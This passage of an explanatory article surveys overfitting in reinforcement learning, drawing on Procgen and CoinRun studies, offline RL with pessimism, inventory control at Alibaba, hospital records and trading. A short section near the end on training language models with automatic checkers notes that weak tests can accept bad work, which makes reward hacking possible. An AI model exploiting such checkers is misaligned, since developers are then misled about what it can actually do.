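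In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss as a share of the total reward did not grow with the horizon. But if the expert's actions are partly random, quadratic growth can be unavoidable.

For continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies to a joint, the theory is less encouraging. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a system that dampens disturbances by itself. The result covers copies that respond smoothly to what they observe, with at most some fixed random noise added. It also covers offline reinforcement learning. The proof uses two systems that look the same in the expert's record, and any copy close to the expert destabilises one of them. The proof therefore depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds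 to its actions. Remedies include recording more varied demonstrations and committing to several actions at a time.

### Values that nobody checked

Offline reinforcement learning tries to improve on the behaviour in a log instead of copying it. Many of its methods estimate the value of each action with the rule

value of an action = reward + γ × (highest estimated value among the next actions)

Taking the highest estimate tends to overstate value because estimates contain errors. Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 0, but each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 1.5. The best of many worthless backtests looks profitable for the same reason. But here the rule also adds the error to the estimated value of the previous action. If every later state adds a similar error, then with γ = 0.99 an estimate ten steps earlier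 is almost 15 too high.

An agent that can act in its environment eventually corrects such errors. It tries the overrated action, gets a lower reward than it predicted, and lowers its estimate. An offline agent cannot try the action. If doctors in a medical log never gave a certain drug to patients with kidney disease, the network extrapolates its estimate for that combination from other patients, and neither further training on the log nor more records from the same doctors would correct it.

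The usual remedy is pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of actions with little data in the log. Suppose one treatment appears 500 times with an average benefit of 1.0, and another appears twice with an average of 1.6. If individual results have a standard deviation of 1, subtracting two standard errors from each average leaves 0.91 for the first and 0.19 for the second. A pessimistic agent therefore chooses the first, which is a mistake if the second is actually better.

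Several practical methods apply this idea. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the value estimates for actions missing from the log. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) restricts the agent to actions similar to those in the log, and implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains the agent without evaluating missing actions.

Pessimism about actions gives an agent no guidance in situations it has never met. Park et al. (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, found that offline agents often do poorly because their policies generalise badly to unfamiliar states, rather than because they choose badly in familiar ones.

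### New levels from old logs

In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) tested how well offline methods handle new environments. They trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of Procgen's 16 games and recorded a million steps per game of the fully trained agents playing. They trained behaviour cloning, CQL, BCQ, IQL and two transformer-based methods on these logs, and tested all of them on 100 new levels.

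Of the methods trained on the log, behaviour cloning did best on both the training levels and the new ones, though PPO itself did better still. Cloning won when the log came from an expert, and also when half of it came from an earlier version of the PPO agent that scored only half as much. The second result is more surprising, because offline reinforcement learning is supposed to do better than cloning when some of the recorded behaviour is poor.

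Mediratta and colleagues also trained and tested the methods on a single level to check that their implementations worked. With the mixed log, offline reinforcement learning matched or beat behaviour cloning in most games. This agrees with Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), who found in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* that offline methods can do much better than copying if rewards are rare or the recorded behaviour is noisy. In Mediratta and colleagues' experiments, offline reinforcement learning lost its advantage when the log covered many levels.

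With the mixed log, offline reinforcement learning didn't overfit noticeably more than behaviour cloning, since the gap between training and new levels was about the same for every method. Behaviour cloning did better on new levels mainly because it had learned the training levels better. Mediratta and colleagues note that existing methods usually underfit in these games. The PPO agents in the Taiwanese study similarly did badly even on their training prices.

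They also raised the number of levels in the log from 200 to as many as 100,000 while keeping its length at a million steps. Scores on new levels rose considerably, and scores on training levels hardly changed. When they instead kept the 200 levels and made the log ten times as long, both scores rose only slightly and the gap between them stayed about the same.

Another approach is to train a model of the game on the log and let the agent practise on levels the model generates. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) reports that an agent trained this way, on generated levels chosen to be informative, beat offline reinforcement learning on new levels of all seven Procgen games tested. Generated levels, like generated prices, are only as good as the model that produces them.

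### The shape of pessimism

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer argued in *Generalization in offline RL* (July 2026) that the structure of an offline agent's pessimism matters more than its amount. Some researchers have suggested instead that pessimism itself prevents offline agents from generalising and should therefore be as mild as possible.

The main example is a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow. The shoulder sits somewhere on a circle, and the hand has to reach the centre. Rotating the whole scene changes nothing important, so an agent that has learned the task from one position should be able to do it from any other. The agent trains with the shoulder in four positions, 90 degrees apart, and is tested with the shoulder at positions all around the circle.

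Weltevrede and colleagues prove two theorems about networks that learn to reproduce a given set of pessimistic values. Both assume that these values lead to the best actions in the training positions and that the network is infinitely wide, a common simplification in theory. The first theorem covers symmetric values, which are lowered in the same way in every training position. If the best action's value also stays far enough above the others, the agent will very probably act optimally in new positions too, however large the pessimism. According to the second theorem, in some problems a mildly pessimistic but asymmetric set of values is certain to give a suboptimal policy in new positions, while a far more pessimistic symmetric set gives an optimal one.

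They then tested ordinary networks on the arm. The table shows average scores over 50 random seeds, with a maximum possible score of about 1. Each cell gives the score in the training positions, then the score in new ones.

| Largest reduction in value | Symmetric pessimism | Asymmetric pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.68 |
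| 10 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.23 |

Greater symmetric pessimism improved the results in new positions, perhaps because it put the best action further ahead of the others. Greater asymmetric pessimism made the results worse. In the last row, the asymmetric agent also failed in training, so only part of its low score reflects poor generalisation.

In real offline learning, the log determines where the agent is pessimistic, and few logs are symmetric. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore trained IQL on logs from only one shoulder position and tried to restore the symmetry with rotated copies of the data. With a log of mixed quality, IQL scored 0.34 around the circle without the copies, 0.68 when it trained on them as extra data, and 0.96 when the researchers instead penalised the policy for giving different outputs for an original and its rotated copy. With a log of poor behaviour, the three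 scores were 0.32, 0.61 and 0.85.

These results come from one simple task whose symmetry the researchers knew in advance, so they do not show that pessimism is harmless in general. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also argues that pessimism can help agents generalise, but in a different setting, where the agent cannot observe which environment it is in.

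### What carries over to price replay

A small trader with a price record avoids the main problem of offline reinforcement learning, which is that the agent cannot test the actions it overrates. A replay simulator can calculate the reward of any trade, so the agent can correct its estimate of an action as soon as it tries it. There is therefore no reason to penalise actions for being rare in the log.

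The agent can try every action on the recorded prices, but it can still overestimate an action's value because it has seen no other prices. For example, it may overrate buying on day 212 because the price happened to rise the next day. Pessimism about prices is therefore the useful kind. Yuan and colleagues applied it by training their value network on the worst of several altered versions of the next day's prices.

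Compounding errors are also limited. If the agent wrongly stays in cash on Monday, its mistake doesn't change Tuesday's price. Only its position is wrong, and it can correct that for a fee. In most cases a mistake costs one day's missed gain and some fees, so total losses grow in proportion to the number of mistakes. The exponential growth in errors that Simchowitz and colleagues describe doesn't arise either, because the simulator's rules for cash and holdings are known. The exceptions are mistakes that the agent can't undo, such as borrowing so much that a single fall in price wipes out the account.

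Large traders have neither advantage. Their orders change later prices, so one mistake can worsen the conditions for the next trade, and the historical record doesn't show what other actions would have earned. For them, trading is close to an ordinary offline reinforcement-learning problem, and it makes sense to be cautious about order sizes missing from the data.

The hidden uncertainty that Ghosh and colleagues describe applies to traders of every size. An agent trained on one stretch of history knows how to act on those days, but in new contexts, several explanations of that history imply different trades. The best strategy from the guessing game only partly works in markets, because a single guess can rule out a wrong label, but a single losing day is very weak evidence. In the example with two possible markets, if daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%, it takes about 43 falls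 to distinguish an average next-day move of +0.3% from zero at the usual significance threshold. This would take about four months if the market falls on half of all trading days. The agent can at least avoid trading during that time, since it can observe the next day's move without holding a position.

A trader also has a better way to hedge than acting at random. Holding half the money in a stock has the same expected gain as tossing a coin to decide whether to invest all of it or none. It carries less risk and avoids the extra trades from random switching, which can be expensive. In the Taiwanese study, the noise PPO used for exploration more than doubled turnover.

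An ensemble can help decide how large a position to take. If several agents trained on different parts of the record disagree about a stock, averaging their portfolios produces a smaller position. Gelissen and Yuan averaged ten agents that differed only in their random seeds. Such agents can all learn the same chance pattern from the record. LEEP's members trained on different levels, so their disagreement is a better guide to what the training data doesn't determine. With a single price history, however, even agents trained on different blocks are exposed to most of the same chance features, including much of the history's average return.

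The experiments by Mediratta and colleagues suggest that more varied data would help more than a longer log of the same conditions. Minute-by-minute prices for the same six years give the agent many more steps, but no additional recessions or changes in interest rates.

Developers can use known symmetries to prepare an agent for some new contexts without collecting more data. If every electricity price doubles, the best schedule for the dam described earlier stays the same. The agent that observed only absolute prices could not learn this from its training years, but developers could have taught it by also training it on copies of the record with all prices multiplied by the same factor. They would have to choose the symmetry carefully, because adding 100 euros to every price does change the best schedule. A dam that buys at 50 and sells at 100 makes a profit, but one that buys at 150 and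 sells at 200 makes a loss, because the 50-euro difference no longer covers the value of the energy lost in pumping and generating.

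## Do agents in games and other problems overfit in the same way?

Agents that play video games memorise their training levels much as trading agents can memorise prices, but researchers can close the generalisation gap in games by adding levels. A program can build any number of levels from the same rules, so researchers can vary how many an agent trains on while holding everything else fixed, which is impossible with real prices.

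### One level of Zelda

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained A2C agents on a simple version of the dungeon game Zelda. The player has to grab a key and leave through a door while avoiding or killing enemies. The game came with five human-designed levels. The table shows average scores after equal amounts of training.

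| Trained on | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 only | 6.97 | −0.45 | −0.53 | 0.07 | −0.58 |
| Level 4 only | −0.51 | 0.99 | 0.04 | −0.35 | 5.93 |
| Levels 0 to 3 | 6.95 | 7.17 | 7.20 | 8.17 | 1.91 |
| A new generated level each time | 2.40 | 1.37 | 1.49 | 2.88 | −0.62 |
| Random play | 0.26 | 0.17 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| Highest possible score | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 8.00 |

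The agents trained on level 0 came close to the maximum score there, but on three of the other four levels they did worse than random play. They had apparently learned a series of moves that suited one map. Training on four levels raised the score on the fifth, but it was still less than a quarter of the maximum.

The agents in the fourth row trained on a new program-generated level in every episode, so memorising a level could not help them. They scored 3.56 out of a possible 6.87 on new levels from the same program, but did worse on levels designed by people. The gap was larger in a second game, Frogs, where agents trained on generated levels of rising difficulty won 57% of new hard levels from the generator and none of the human-designed ones. An agent trained on synthetic prices could likewise do well on new prices from the same generator and fail on real ones.

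### Mazes with random rewards

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on sets of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 mazes, in which they collected objects that added or subtracted points. The best agents reached the highest possible training score with every set, but they scored poorly on new mazes after training on 10 mazes and much better after training on 10,000. Once agents have perfect training scores, those scores can't be used to predict which agents will do better on new mazes.

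The researchers then made the rewards random, like the price changes of the imaginary stock. For each object in each training maze, they reversed the sign of its value with a probability of one half, and kept that value whenever the maze came up again. An object's appearance then did not predict its value, so an agent could score well only by remembering individual mazes. With small training sets, the agents still came close to the maximum score. Even with 10,000 of the hardest mazes, they scored well above random play.

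Starting the agent from random positions and making it repeat its previous action a quarter of the time are common precautions, but neither reliably prevented this. The agent could still recognise where it was, as with Hudson River Trading's random starting states.

### How many levels close the gap?

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured the gap between performance on training levels and new levels in CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained PPO agents for 256 million steps on sets of levels of different sizes, using a 3-layer and a 15-layer image network. Each cell gives the percentage of training levels solved, then the percentage of new levels solved.

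| Training levels | 3-layer network | 15-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 / 67 | 99 / 67 |
| 500 | 98 / 71 | 99 / 80 |
| 1,000 | 96 / 73 | 98 / 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 / 78 | 98 / 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 / 88 | 98 / 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 / 90 | 98 / 98 |

The agents with unlimited levels played about 2 million different ones. An agent with 100 levels that played the same total number would play each about 20,000 times. That is far more than the 265 passes through a price record described earlier.

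The 15-layer network solved at least as many training levels as the smaller one, except for a negligible shortfall when trained on 100 levels. When trained on 500 or more, it also did much better on new levels. So a more capable network does not always overfit more. It may be better at finding rules that hold across levels, if the training levels are varied enough for those rules to help.

The number of levels needed depends heavily on the task. In mazes where the agent saw only its immediate surroundings, 16,000 training mazes still left a gap of 12 percentage points, and the gap disappeared only at 128,000. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) found that about ten random starting points were enough for an agent to learn to swing up a two-part arm, and five were enough for a robot arm that throws a ball into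 a box. When the researchers placed five boxes in the scene and told the agent which one was the target, it still overfitted with 100 starting points.

They also trained agents to uncover real images, either handwritten digits or photographs, piece by piece and name what each one showed. A gap between training and test performance remained even after training on 10,000 images. They suggest that the simulated tasks were easier because they contain little noise and few misleading patterns. Daily stock returns are noisier still, so a developer probably needs more price data than the counts from games, but cannot use those counts to work out how much.

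Besides reducing overfitting, adding training levels can help an agent learn the training levels themselves. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins, the training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, as expected if more levels are harder to memorise. It then rose to 15.2 with 409,600 levels. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to the mix of easy and hard levels, because agents can learn skills on the easy levels that they need for the hard ones.

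The researchers also tried the usual remedies from supervised learning on agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels. Penalising large weights and covering random parts of the image both improved results on new levels. Making the agent's actions more random helped most, even though similar measures had failed in the mazes with random rewards. In trading, more random actions would also raise costs.

### A game that always starts the same way

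The Procgen benchmark extended these tests to 16 games. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels from each game. In almost every game, the agents overfitted strongly to small sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

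One of their experiments closely resembles the replay of a price record. The agents played levels in a fixed order. Each episode started at the first level, advanced whenever the agent completed a level, and ended when the agent failed. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. But when the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

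The agents rarely got past the 20th level, so they practised on few levels and saw the earliest ones most. A trading agent does reach the later years, because a price record does not end when the agent makes a bad trade, but it also sees those years in the same order every time.

### Recent results on Procgen

Researchers now often train on 200 levels of each game, which is too few to close the gap, and try to improve scores on new levels by other means. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) changes one step in the standard 15-layer network. The original network turns the image into a grid of features and passes on every cell, so later layers receive each feature's exact position. The new version averages each feature over the whole grid, which keeps information about what is in the image but discards most of the information about where it is.

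The largest network of the new type scored 17% higher on new levels than the original design, with 35% fewer parameters. In the easy setting, the two designs did almost equally well on the training levels, so most of the improvement came from better generalisation. One plausible reason is that exact positions help a network recognise individual levels. The compression of market data described earlier works in a similar way.

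*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) reports an average score of 0.40 on new levels for a more stable method related to DQN, compared with 0.33 for PPO. The scale runs from about 0 for a trivial policy to 1 for the best possible score. Three games with rare rewards or long mazes (Chaser, Heist and Maze) remained difficult. The PPO score comes from the original benchmark, so the comparison is not with the best current methods. The averages cover only new levels, so they cannot show how much of the 0.60 shortfall is overfitting and how much is a failure to learn the games at all.

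### Comparing the gap with random play

A generalisation gap is hard to interpret without knowing what an agent would score by chance. In the September 2026 Procgen study, Keshari therefore measured a random floor, which is the average score of an agent that picks every action at random on the same levels and in the same test program. Measuring it takes only minutes. The table shows how the floor helps interpret the gap for agents trained on 200 levels.

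| | Training levels | New levels | Random play on new levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner, actions sampled from PPO's probabilities | 7.48 | 5.93 | 1.17 | 1.55 |
| Miner, most probable action | 1.21 | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.61 |
| Coinrun, actions sampled | 5.74 | 5.72 | 3.28 | 0.02 |
| Heist, actions sampled, longer training | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.15 | 3.94 |

The first two rows describe the same trained agents. The gap is smaller when the agents take the most probable action, but only because they then do badly everywhere.

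The gap of 0.02 in Coinrun is weak evidence that 200 levels are enough, because the agents probably had not trained long enough to memorise much. They trained for only 8 million steps and scored 5.72 out of 10. In the 2018 experiment, which had a different set-up, agents with 100 or 500 levels trained 32 times as long and had gaps of 19 to 33 percentage points.

Heist shows the opposite problem. The agents learned their training levels fairly well but did no better than chance on new ones. Nothing measurable had carried over from training, which a gap of 3.94 alone would not show.

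*Imagined Autocurricula* reports some scores below those of random play in Keshari's tests. Its agent, trained inside a learned model of the games, scored 2.91 on new Heist levels. That was 38% more than the best competing method, but random play scored 3.15. In Miner, three offline reinforcement-learning methods scored between 0.32 and 0.50, while random play scored 1.17. The two studies may have set up the games differently, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of these rankings are between agents that had learned very little.

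Several other details can change a reported gap. Keshari examined the code behind 12 earlier Procgen studies. All 11 that tested agents on new levels sampled the actions of their PPO-type agents, but nine of them did so without an explicit choice in the test code. He also compared two networks on Heist, and the p-value for their difference on new levels ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 depending on which levels the test program drew. He recommends testing one fixed version of the agent, stating how it picks actions, and choosing the statistical tests in advance.

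For a trading agent, the equivalent of the floor is a set of random portfolios with the same turnover, which Lin and colleagues used in the Taiwanese study. But an agent that beats its random baseline can still play a game poorly or earn less than buy-and-hold.

### Inventory control, where replay has worked

A retailer has to decide how many units of each product to order and when. The right order depends mostly on context, such as customer demand, the season and planned promotions. If a shop has 80 units and customers want 30, it will have 50 left regardless of which policy ordered the stock. Developers can therefore replay recorded demand and calculate what any series of orders would have earned, as they can with trades. This is the exogenous-input setting described earlier.

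Early results were mixed. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), research from 2022 found that deep reinforcement learning could match good rules of thumb on some classic inventory problems, but only after resource-intensive tuning, and specialised methods often beat it.

The survey describes a very different outcome at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Since October 2025, the algorithm introduced in *DeepStock* (2026) has controlled the restocking of every product that Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall shopping site, which covers more than 100,000 products and over a million combinations of product and warehouse. Its objective gives equal weight to reducing the share of products out of stock by one percentage point and reducing the time goods spend in storage by about two days.

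Standard algorithms were very sensitive to their settings and sometimes produced orders that nobody could explain, so the developers built simple inventory rules into the policy. One is the base-stock rule, which sets a target level and orders enough to reach it. With a target of 120 units and 80 in stock or on the way, the order is 40. The network then only has to learn a sensible target, because the rule already makes the order smaller when there is more stock.

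Alibaba deployed a version of DDPG with these restrictions. In tests on 55,000 past demand histories of 90 days each, it had done best, beating a method that calculates directly through the simulator's formulas. A similar direct method won the option-hedging comparison described earlier, so the ranking of algorithms does not carry over from one problem to another.

Having many products also eases the trade-off between using only recent data and using more data. The developers aim to retrain every month and a half on the latest 90 days. That would be far too little data for an agent that trades one stock, but Alibaba has 90 days of demand for each of 100,000 products, so it can discard old data and still have many traces. The traces are not independent, since a holiday or a recession affects many products at once, but each product's demand also varies a lot on its own.

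### Trials on real products

A company can also test an inventory agent by assigning it some products at random, leaving the others to the existing system and comparing the results over the same months. An investor cannot easily run a similar test. *Deep Inventory Management* (2022) reports such a trial in one of the world's largest supply chains, using an agent trained in a simulator built from historical data, and describes the results as promising.

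*Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) describes three more trials at a large online retailer, covering thousands of products over several months. Compared with the existing base-stock policy, the agents changed the amount of stock by −15.2%, +11.1% and +3.3%, all statistically significant. The direction of the change alone doesn't show which policy was better, because holding less stock saves storage costs but can lose sales.

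The first trial did provide a direct check on simulator error. Its agent had trained in a simulator with a simple model of delivery times. The researchers replayed the same data in that simulator and in a newer one with a more general model of how much of an order arrives and when. They concluded that the newer simulator captured the real change in stock. Traders rarely have such evidence, especially about the effect of large orders.

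Replay has limits in inventory control too. If a product sold out at noon, the record contains the morning's sales but not what customers would have bought in the afternoon. An agent that treats recorded sales as total demand will order too little again.

A second problem arises when the agent also decides where to keep the stock. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) gives the example of a company that has kept most of its goods in New York and ships from there to customers in Los Angeles. A model trained only on the company's past records may predict badly what would happen if a policy moved goods to Los Angeles, because the move would change which warehouse ships each order. Customer demand is still context, but shipping depends on the agent's decisions, much as later prices depend on a large trader's orders.

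### Treatments that patients did not receive

This problem arises at every step in hospital records, because a treatment changes the patient's later condition. Developers therefore need offline reinforcement learning instead of replay, and a way to judge a new policy without trying it on patients.

The simplest way to test a new treatment policy on past records is to look only at patients whose doctors happened to do what it recommends. Suppose the policy agrees with the doctors on 80% of decisions, independently each time. If each patient's treatment involves ten decisions, about 11% of patients (0.8^10) received exactly the recommended course, or around 1,070 out of 10,000. With 50 decisions per patient, the expected number is 0.14, so probably no patient would match. More refined estimates use partial matches or a model of the disease, but then the result depends on the model's assumptions.

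Records can also mislead because doctors choose treatments based on the patient's condition. Imagine a drug that reduces deaths from 40% to 30% among severely ill patients and from 8% to 5% among mildly ill ones. If nine in ten patients who receive the drug are severely ill, 27.5% of them die. If only one in ten of the patients who don't receive it is severely ill, 11.2% of them die. A learner that compared the two groups would conclude that the drug increases the risk of death, although it reduces that risk for both severely and mildly ill patients. The learner can correct this mistake if the records include how ill each patient was, but not if the doctor judged this at the bedside and didn't record it.

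More records from the same hospital would make the answer more precise but still wrong, whereas more data fixed the overfitting in the mazes. A small trader doesn't have the hospital's problem, because a replay simulator can score any trade.

### Language models trained on fixed tasks

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks with checkable results, such as programming exercises with automatic tests. The model attempts each task several times, the checker scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. The tasks play the same role as the levels used to train a game-playing agent. If training repeats the same exercises many times, the model can learn their answers instead of a method for solving similar exercises.

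The two remedies from games also apply here. Developers can hold back some tasks for testing and add new ones. New tasks are easier to get than new price history, but each needs a reliable checker, so they take more work to make than CoinRun levels. Rewards are also much less noisy than stock returns, because a program that passes its tests will normally pass them again, whereas a good trade can lose money through bad luck.

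Developers could adapt the maze experiment with random rewards to measure memorisation. They could assign wrong answers at random to some training questions and see whether the model learns to give them. A model that learned to give them would have memorised them, since no general method leads to those answers.

A held-out test can miss two other problems. The model may have already read the test tasks and their solutions in the text it was first trained on, just as it may have read past stock prices there. The checker may also accept bad work. If the tests for a prime-number program try only 2, 9 and 13, a program that labels every number except 9 as prime will pass. Similarly, a trading simulator that fills orders at impossible prices can reward bad strategies. If the held-out tasks have equally weak checkers, the training and test scores will both be high, so comparing them will not expose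 the problem.

### Five properties compared

The table compares these fields with trading. The entries for hospitals and language models are judgements based on how the problems are set up, while those for games, inventory and trading also draw on experiments.

| | Supply of new traces | Strength of signal | Stability | Effect of the agent on its surroundings | Knowledge of what other actions would have earned |
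|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games with generated levels | Unlimited | Strong | Rules stay fixed | Large, but the game calculates it | Complete, because the agent can try them |
| Inventory control | Large, with one demand history per product | Fairly strong, with seasons and planned promotions | Demand changes, but frequent retraining is possible | Small on demand, larger on shipping | Good, except after a product sold out |
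| Hospital treatment | Grows only as new patients arrive | Moderate, since patients respond differently | Changes with patients and medical practice | Large, because treatment changes the patient | Poor, because each patient received only one course of treatment |
| Language models on fixed tasks | People can write more, with a checker for each | Strong if the checker is reliable | High for mathematics, lower for software | Varies, but developers can usually reset the task | Good, because the model can try again |
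| Trading on daily prices | One history, which grows by a day each day | Very weak | Low, since patterns fade or reverse | Negligible for small orders, substantial for large ones | Nearly complete for small orders, poor for large ones |
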